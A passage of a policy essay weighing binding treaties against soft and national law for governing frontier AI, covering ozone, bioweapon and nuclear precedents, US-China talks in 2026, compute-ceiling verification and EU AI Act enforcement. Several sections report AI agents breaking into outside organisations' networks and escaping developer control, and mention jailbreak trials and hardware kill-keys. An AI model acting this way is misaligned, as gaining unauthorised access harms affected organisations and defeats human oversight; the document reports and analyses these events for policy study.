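The North Sea group was small and rich, and its voters could see the damage. Soft law did worse where governments had less reason to act. In 2010 the WHO adopted a voluntary code, with no penalties, to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers that poorer countries need, but the rich countries wanted those workers. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* covers four high-income countries, where most interviewees reported no significant change in policy because of the code, either after eleven months or after four years.

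These comparisons suggest that making an agreement binding adds less by itself than supporters often assume. They don't rule out an effect, because governments choose the form and may save voluntary declarations for problems they are already keen to solve.

### Ozone, germs and nuclear material

Writers on AI governance often cite three treaty systems as models or warnings. All three are binding, so their binding status cannot explain the differences between them.

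**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments report how much they produce, import and export each year. No international inspectors visit factories, but scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

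Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries pay for much of the switch to safer chemicals through a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs to factories in poorer countries. Poorer countries also got more time to comply. When Russia and several neighbours failed to meet their limits in the 1990s, the other parties combined financial help with closer reporting and restrictions on exports. The protocol also bars trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside, so staying out meant losing more trade as other countries joined.

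Parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that finds most other environmental treaties weak. Chemical companies made the phase-out easier by developing substitutes that they could sell at a profit. Governments had no similarly easy solution when they negotiated over plastic waste, and those talks collapsed in August 2025, as Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* recounts.

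**The Biological Weapons Convention** of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Since the 1980s parties have exchanged forms describing their laboratories, though many do not submit them. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Each state pays for its own compliance, and the parties share the cost of meetings and a very small support office.

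The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Other parties could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and it never faced a formal penalty.

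The convention still gives governments a legal basis for further rules. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that states could interpret it, together with a Security Council resolution, as requiring companies to screen orders for artificial DNA. The paper also says that even this interpretation would likely be difficult to agree on.

**Nuclear safeguards** are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency makes under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations using seals, cameras and samples. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only by choice. The agency's members pay for the system through its budget, with rich countries contributing most. States that give up weapons are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

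Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on declared sites, and they discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency reported the country to the Security Council, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran has faced UN sanctions over its nuclear programme. In these cases, detection gave other states time to respond, but it did not guarantee that they would agree on a response or that it would work.

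The political consensus behind the treaty has weakened. Its 190 parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and could not agree on a final document (Meyer 2026), the third such failure in a row. War on the Rocks reports that the immediate dispute was over American insistence on naming Iran's violations. The safeguards agreements are still in force.

Advanced AI has something in common with each case:

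| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can detect | Chemicals in the air | Very little | Material and activity at declared sites | Large data centres, but hardly any copied models |
| Suppliers | A few large chemical firms at first | Many laboratories | Few enrichment and reprocessing plants | Few makers of advanced chips |
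| Civilian use | Mostly replaceable | Essential to medicine | Nuclear power, which inspectors can monitor | Spread across the economy |
| Gain from cheating | Mostly commercial | Military, but uncertain | Large military advantage | Possibly very large, both commercial and military |

The early stage of AI development most resembles the nuclear case, because developers need scarce, expensive chips and data centres that inspectors could count. A finished model is closer to the biological case, because it has both peaceful and harmful uses and someone can copy it onto a few drives. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore have more to check before and during training than after a model had spread.

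The Montreal Protocol on ozone has the best record, but its situation least resembles that of AI. Nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence, and a country might gain far more by staying outside an AI agreement than a refrigerator maker could by staying outside the protocol. The protocol's funding and trade rules are still useful models. A fund could pay for safety testing or access to computing power in poorer countries, and a ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside the agreement would resemble the protocol's trade restrictions. Such a ban would work best if the states that make and buy most of the chips had joined.

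### How the Council of Europe's convention compares

The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding in form but has few of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol. Its parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must prevent its use to undermine democratic institutions, and their transparency rules should include identifying AI-generated content to users, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They must also assess and reduce risks and provide remedies for people whose rights AI violates. The convention requires them to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but they can meet that duty without imposing either.

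The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about advanced AI. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, and it excludes research on systems not yet available for use unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trained a dangerous model and kept it inside the company might therefore fall outside the convention as long as its tests appeared harmless.

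The convention also lets each party choose how it deals with private companies. The EU relies on its AI Act, which was already law, so ratification required little new from it in this area. Downs and colleagues would call that shallow cooperation, although the treaty could make it harder for the EU to weaken the Act later.

Parties to the convention report on their own performance to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. This gives the convention transparency and some oversight but no penalties, and Hoffman and colleagues found no measurable benefit from that combination. The convention would have to work mainly through national courts, regulators and campaigners, as Simmons describes.

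The convention cannot change what states do as a treaty in force before 2027. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl still listed only the EU's ratification, and even if the others needed had followed at once, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until February 2027. Governments have been far more willing to sign than to ratify. Ten parties signed on the opening day in September 2024, and eleven more had signed by June 2026. Fifteen of the 21 signatories are Council of Europe members, enough to bring the convention into force if their parliaments approve it.

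Governments could later add a stricter protocol on advanced AI, as they did with tobacco. Parties to the WHO's 2003 tobacco convention adopted their first protocol, on illegal trade, in 2012, and it took effect in 2018. On the same schedule, the AI convention would gain its first protocol in 2033, which would take effect in 2039.

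## Could the United States and China agree on binding rules now?

A stricter protocol in 2039 would come too late for most people who want one. An agreement on frontier AI would also achieve little without the United States and China. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither has publicly offered to accept a legal limit on the models its developers build.

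### Why an agreement looks out of reach

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht is pessimistic about an agreement because he thinks Washington has little to gain from a treaty. Most frontier models are American, so if there were strong political demand for stricter rules, state or federal governments could impose them without consulting other countries. Washington mostly wants other things from foreign governments, such as manufacturing, military bases or help with export controls.

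Inspection is another obstacle. To prove they were keeping an agreement, both powers might have to let outsiders examine model weights and training processes, or at least disclose how much computation a model had used. China has an extra reason to refuse, because inspectors counting its chips could find smuggled ones.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the same view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London research institute. They say the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights. Their reasoning is so close to Leicht's that the two should not count as independent findings. Both also infer what each government would refuse by looking at its interests, since neither government has publicly rejected a detailed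 offer.

Smaller powers have little leverage to change this. Leicht observes that their governments know less about AI than the US and Chinese governments, which may treat any proposal from a smaller power as an attempt to catch up. A country that followed a Chinese-led process would also risk losing access to American chips and models.

Governments also change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. When EU lawmakers had to rework the draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, ministers and heads of government took over from technical officials and had little reason to trust compromises reached by others with different priorities. Leicht expects the same in any long international negotiation. If talks began with deepfakes and jobs, security officials could later take over and reopen every clause.

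*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of any authority above states, which leaves each government unsure what the others intend. AI makes this worse because one breakthrough can bring both economic and military advantages. The paper also blames problems in international institutions, which now have more members, harder problems and overlapping mandates. Governments can also endorse the same principle but interpret it differently. All G20 governments endorse fairness in AI, but the EU restricts facial recognition on fairness grounds while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity.

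Yet Roberts and colleagues think these obstacles can be overcome. So few countries can develop and regulate advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. In health policy, by comparison, far more governments have to cooperate.

The same rule would also burden the two countries differently. Under a common ceiling on training runs, American developers would give up much of the benefit of having about five times as much computing power, while Chinese developers could catch up by reaching the ceiling. Inspection would probably be a greater burden for China. In principle, the United States could ease its chip controls in return for inspection access to Chinese data centres. A Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that those controls undermined prospects for cooperation.

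But that offer may be losing its value. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### How strong are the replies?

Rivals have limited their most important weapons before. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against nuclear missiles, including some they had not yet developed. Their 1991 treaty on strategic arms, START, had detailed technical limits and elaborate verification, as Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). So secrecy about weapons does not always rule out inspection.

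These agreements came after both sides had been badly frightened. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, and the missile defence treaty came ten years later. Finke thinks such fear led governments to accept nuclear inspections that would otherwise have seemed too costly or intrusive. The expense of an arms race can have a similar effect. Leicht recalls that the great naval powers kept building warships for four years after the First World War. They agreed to limits in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. The precedents show that rivals can make such agreements, but usually after a race has become frightening or expensive.

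Both governments say they fear losing control of AI. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump at their November meeting that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said that "we have to be careful" with the technology but also called it "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The day after the meeting, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for all AI.

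That last remark is the discouraging one under the model of the race described earlier, because a president who believes the winner takes everything highly values racing alone, whatever he thinks of the danger.

Another reply is that a refusal today is weak evidence that governments will refuse next year. Leicht argues that governments' views of AI can change quickly enough to undo a half-finished treaty, and if so, they can also change quickly enough to undo a refusal. He expected the chance of a "wake-up call" to shrink as policymakers got used to AI progress. But in 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems, the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two meetings within two months.

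Washington may also want more from Beijing than he acknowledged. In November Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks, a problem that American law alone cannot solve. He did not propose joint limits, though, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

### What did the diplomacy of 2025 and 2026 produce?

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, a newspaper column by Nawar, an economist at Cairo University. The United States and Britain refused, saying that the text lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security. A year later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Nawar argues that it did so because the New Delhi text was strictly voluntary, while the Paris statement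 could have led to international constraints.

The Paris statement did not create legal duties either, so legal form alone cannot explain the difference. If Nawar is right, American officials objected to where a voluntary statement might lead. This is awkward for people who expect soft law to lead to hard law, because a government that foresees binding rules may refuse to sign even a voluntary statement.

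Finland and Norway's appeal for human control of frontier AI, launched on 21 September 2026, had a similar gap. The EU, Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore backed it, but India, the United States and China did not, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The next day Trump promised the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle the technology. The signatories could require independent testing of companies that sell in their markets, but not of an American or Chinese laboratory that keeps a model to itself. This fits Leicht's view of smaller powers' leverage, though the appeal fits less well with his claim that they do not take AI seriously.

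The United States and China made more progress bilaterally. During Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

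The two countries had already held a first session that month within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead those consultations, chaired it. This setting makes it easier to bargain over chips and safety together, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about AI incidents.

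Part of the promised follow-up took place. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

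The understanding is thin. VOA reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz, so the specific promise rests on the American account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have not said what counts as a major action, or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The new understanding is broader but less precise than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which was that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

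The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, but it is unconfirmed whether the session took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Washington would have little to offer on that subject at present, because it could not promise Beijing that every American developer would submit to a test. Tanner and colleagues explain that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, but that the arrangement is voluntary and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

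Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

After the meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", although he has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation". The two statements are compatible if he means rules that each country adopts for itself. Two governments could adopt matching national rules without signing anything binding, and each could drop its rules if the other did.

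### A case study: the autonomous-weapons talks

In 2014, the UN began discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 was meant to decide what would follow. Nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed, according to Mother Jones (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked states to draft such rules within a year. Instead, states gave themselves until 2028 and left open whether any accord would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

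The procedure helps to explain the result. States held the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, so a proposal fails if one country objects. If each of the 128 had a 99% chance of accepting a text and decided independently, the chance that nobody would object would be only about 28%. In practice, governments don't decide independently, and a small state will rarely block a text alone, but a large arms producer can do so with few consequences. Negotiators who know this weaken the text in advance.

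Supporters of a ban could leave the forum and negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did in 1997 after failing to get a complete ban on anti-personnel mines under the same convention. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. Those powers can veto the text in a consensus forum, but a treaty made outside it usually goes ahead without them.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are an imperfect guide to whether the two countries could agree on civilian frontier models. Many states and armed groups can afford to buy or build autonomous weapons, and armies already use partly autonomous drones in war. But only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need huge numbers of chips to do it. An agreement between two powers also wouldn't need the consensus of 128 members, as the Geneva talks do. And each country has its own reason for restraint, because a model that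 escaped its developer's control could harm the country that built it, whereas a weapon is supposed to harm the enemy.

In other ways, frontier models may be harder to limit. They have far greater commercial value, and they also have military uses. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. A ceiling on civilian training could therefore also limit future military tools, and generals might object to it as strongly as they do to rules on drones.

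American diplomats opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in the same week that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on human involvement in major military actions. The two subjects differ, since a drone can pick its own target within an operation that a human approved. Still, the American government seems more willing to accept the idea of human control than a legal duty to maintain it.

### What could inspectors verify?

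The United States and China would first have to agree on what to limit. Most proposals use training computation as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. The amount of computation depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run.

The chips and power that a forbidden training run would need give a rough idea of how easily outsiders could see it. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would need about 3,200 chips for 90 days and 4.5 megawatts of power, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, training uses 40% of this capacity, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. A run 100 times larger would need about 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts over the same period.

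Satellites can detect the construction, power lines and cooling equipment of a 450-megawatt site, and its owner would struggle to hide the electricity use. A 4.5-megawatt site looks like many ordinary data centres, so the parties would have to rely more on chip records to enforce a limit that low. Very few companies make advanced chips, so a register could track each one from factory to owner, but it would miss chips smuggled or bought before the register began.

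The same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and neither satellites nor a register can show which its chips are doing. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the site, reliable usage records from the chips, or both. They might require a developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training, and then repeat a small part of the training to see whether the results matched. They would also have to check that several apparently small runs were not parts of one large run. These checks could expose secrets that both governments want to protect.

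Even good inspectors would miss some activity because, as Finke notes, a ceiling on computation does not stop progress in algorithms or training data. Suppose algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given capability each year. After five years, a run at the ceiling could match one that would have needed 32 times as much computation at the start. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to cut a ceiling of 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10²³, which 100 chips could reach in 90 days. Inspectors would then have to find a few racks of equipment instead of large buildings. A ceiling can therefore delay access to a capability, but verification becomes harder the longer the parties rely on it.

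Assessments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that governments are not ready to agree on binding rules. In 2025 Leicht saw real progress in making verification technically possible, but little in making it acceptable to suspicious governments. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues were still calling for more investment in monitoring, evaluation and controls built into hardware.

Finke, writing in July, describes proposals by Aarne and Petrie and by Scher and Thiergart for the parties to jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any party could then stop development by withholding its key. He assumes that governments will not have such a system when they sign an agreement. Without it, he thinks, a great power's main reason to comply would be its reputation. None of these informed judgements comes from a trial of a working inspection system.

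Some commitments need much less access. For example, two governments can exchange testing methods without showing each other a model's weights. A duty to report serious incidents is harder to check, since a government could hide an accident inside a laboratory. But the other side would often notice an attack that reached its own networks.

### Would a way out make it easier to join?

A government that expects its view of AI to change will want to know how it can leave an agreement. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that it will gain 3 from a ceiling on training, and a 30% chance that circumstances will change and it will lose 10 by staying bound. The expected value of joining is 2.1 minus 3, or −0.9, so it stays out. If an exit clause would reduce the possible loss to 2, the expected value becomes 2.1 minus 0.6, or 1.5, and it joins. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the effect on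 the other party, which gains less assurance from a partner who can leave easily.

Finke compared the exit terms of eight treaties and treaty systems on weapons, climate and ozone. None set out conditions under which the treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly said when a dissatisfied state could leave:

- START lasted 15 years and had the usual arms control clause on extraordinary events, with six months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date but a similar clause, and the United States left it in 2002.
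- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its parties for about 14 years. After that, one party could end the treaty with two years' notice and without giving a reason.
- The Paris climate agreement did not allow withdrawal in its first three years and requires a year's notice. The United States has used this clause twice.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A cautious government might therefore refuse to sign such a treaty, or might sign and later cheat.

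Finke recommends a five-year ceiling on the computation used to train AI. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the ceiling, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

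The notice period is based on how fast an outsider might catch up. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips for a frontier training run and began to build a data centre, the parties would need time to respond. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Four months' notice is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

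A party worried about its partner might want much longer notice of withdrawal. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones by the estimate Finke uses, so a four-month surprise would be large compared with that gap. A government could also plan and finance a data centre before announcing that it was leaving. A short notice period makes the agreement more attractive to a hesitant state but less reassuring to everyone else. A fixed end date has a similar drawback, because developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last year preparing to expand.

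Deciding when to raise the ceiling could be harder still. Governments might do so once a capable model resists attempts to make it produce harmful content. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none broke its defences in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If governments had relied on the first result, they would have raised the ceiling too early.

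Good exit terms can persuade a government that is already close to joining, but they cannot make a government fear AI. Finke's proposal assumes that the parties fear AI roughly as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Xi and Trump have both expressed concern, but Trump's public statements show far less fear than that.

### A global treaty, a bilateral deal or an agreement among the willing

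"Binding international rules" can refer to agreements with very different chances of success.

| Form | Who must agree | What it could achieve | Main weakness | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global treaty | Most states, including the leading powers | Common limits with few places to escape them | Slow; powerful states can block or weaken it | No negotiations on limits for frontier AI |
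| US–China deal | Two governments | Limits or reporting duties for most frontier developers | Leaves out other states; depends on relations between the two | A dialogue and an agreed incident channel; nothing binding |
| Agreement among the willing | Any group of states | Shared testing rules and conditions for selling in members' markets | Does not bind the leading powers if they stay out | Non-binding appeal by 20 countries and the EU |

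Most of the pessimistic arguments are strongest against a global treaty. It would face the institutional problems that Roberts and colleagues describe, and governments could change their minds during the years of negotiation.

Willing states can move sooner, but what they achieve depends on which states join. Finke notes that 95 states have signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of them has any. Some groups form around China or the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, and that Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and mineral supplies, has 24 signatories. These groups may make cooperation easier among their members but harder between Washington and Beijing.

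A deal between the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power that the UN panel counted. It would not have to go through a forum that decides by consensus, and it might not need the US Senate's approval. A formal treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, but a president can make some agreements that are binding under international law without it. A later president could abandon such an agreement more easily than a treaty.

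The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Leicht considers the most useful model, dealt with one danger from one country. China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied. But it was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and the United States left it in 2018.

A binding ceiling on training is not achievable for now, because neither government has accepted the inspections it would need and American officials say openly that they intend to win the AI race. Making the incident channel binding is more realistic. For example, the two governments could create a legal duty to report, within 48 hours of discovery, any AI system that gains unauthorised access to networks in the other country. That rule would be precise, and it would not require either side to reveal its models' weights or restrict what developers could train.

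## Should national law come before an international agreement?

Supporters of putting national law first argue that a government can hardly guarantee an international commitment it cannot enforce at home. A government that promises another to report AI incidents within 48 hours, for example, can keep that promise only if developers have to tell it about them. Countries also already have courts and regulators, while the parties to a treaty would have to create an inspectorate and agree on who pays for it.

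A few national laws would cover most of the industry. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) observes that only a small number of countries have frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so even one American state can regulate much of the field.

National law can reach foreign companies too, because a government can set conditions for selling in its market. If the market is large, a company may follow its rules everywhere to avoid maintaining several versions of a product. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, after the EU, whose rules companies have applied worldwide. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach for now. That left "national frameworks applied globally", as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations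 Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026).

National rules can also create support for a treaty. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, partly because it feared that Congress would otherwise restrict American companies alone. An AI developer under strict rules at home would have a similar reason to want its foreign rivals held to the same rules.

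### Where national law falls short

A company can avoid a country's rules by keeping its product out of that country. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, warned in December 2026 that some services might leave states where compliance was too difficult.

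Leaving a big market is expensive. A developer that earns €500 million a year in Europe will not give up that revenue to avoid €50 million in compliance costs. But it may well delay the European launch and sell the model elsewhere in the meantime. EU officials can take a model off the European market but cannot stop an American company from selling it to Americans. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, reports growing doubts about the EU's influence on global rules, although she thinks the size of its market still gives it considerable power.

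National rules can also conflict. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Contradictions like this are harder to deal with than differences such as two reporting deadlines, because a company can satisfy both deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

For people worried about a race, the most serious objection is that national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. In the model described earlier, a state that was alone in restraining its developers got the worst result. But publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident barely slows a developer down, so a country can require both without waiting for others. For limits that would slow developers more, a legislature could pass a law that restricts large training runs only once named rivals have adopted matching rules. Each country would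 still need a way to check the others' compliance, which is also the hard part of a treaty.

### How the EU joins hard and soft law

The EU's AI Act is the fullest test of this approach so far, although it covers 27 countries rather than one. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before that date.

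Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They must test these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and cyberattack.

These duties are binding but broad, and the code of practice supplies the detail. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. Companies may sign the code or show another way that they comply with the Act.

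The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that AI developers that refuse to sign the EU code of practice can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. When the Commission confirmed the code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

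Officials can clarify the code without amending the Act. For example, one commitment requires companies to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, provides a checklist for assigning the four required roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the controls work. The assurance role addresses the lack of internal audit that Stelling and colleagues found in most company frameworks.

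### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The Commission's AI Office could only encourage compliance at first. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel it, in steps that Christoph describes:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code.
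3. Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply or reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the second or third step, the office can hold talks with the company under Article 93. If the company offers commitments on a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make them legally binding. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty within a single case, without a new law.

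The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. Skipping a required safeguard that costs €150 million would then be profitable only if the chance of that fine was below one in four.

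The office began with information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The inclusion of Chinese companies, reported by the news site Arab48, shows that the EU is trying to use its market to reach developers in both leading AI powers.

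OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

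These cases may show whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory. It exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's binding rules leave much the same gap for models that a company keeps to itself as the Council of Europe's convention does.

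The office also has limited staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the total at 145, including 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The office faces political pressure too. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Four months of requests are too little evidence to say whether the Act makes models safer, but the requests did get the office more than the documents that the two companies had chosen to share.

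### The postponement of 2026

Legislators can also loosen binding rules. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in July 2026 an amending law known as the omnibus took effect, moving the main dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The EU took about three years to turn its draft into law, but about eight months to postpone part of it. Christoph notes that the Commission tied its proposed delay to whether technical standards and the bodies that would check compliance were ready. So the postponement is also evidence against simply ranking hard law above standards, because companies could not easily follow the EU's binding duties until a standard existed.

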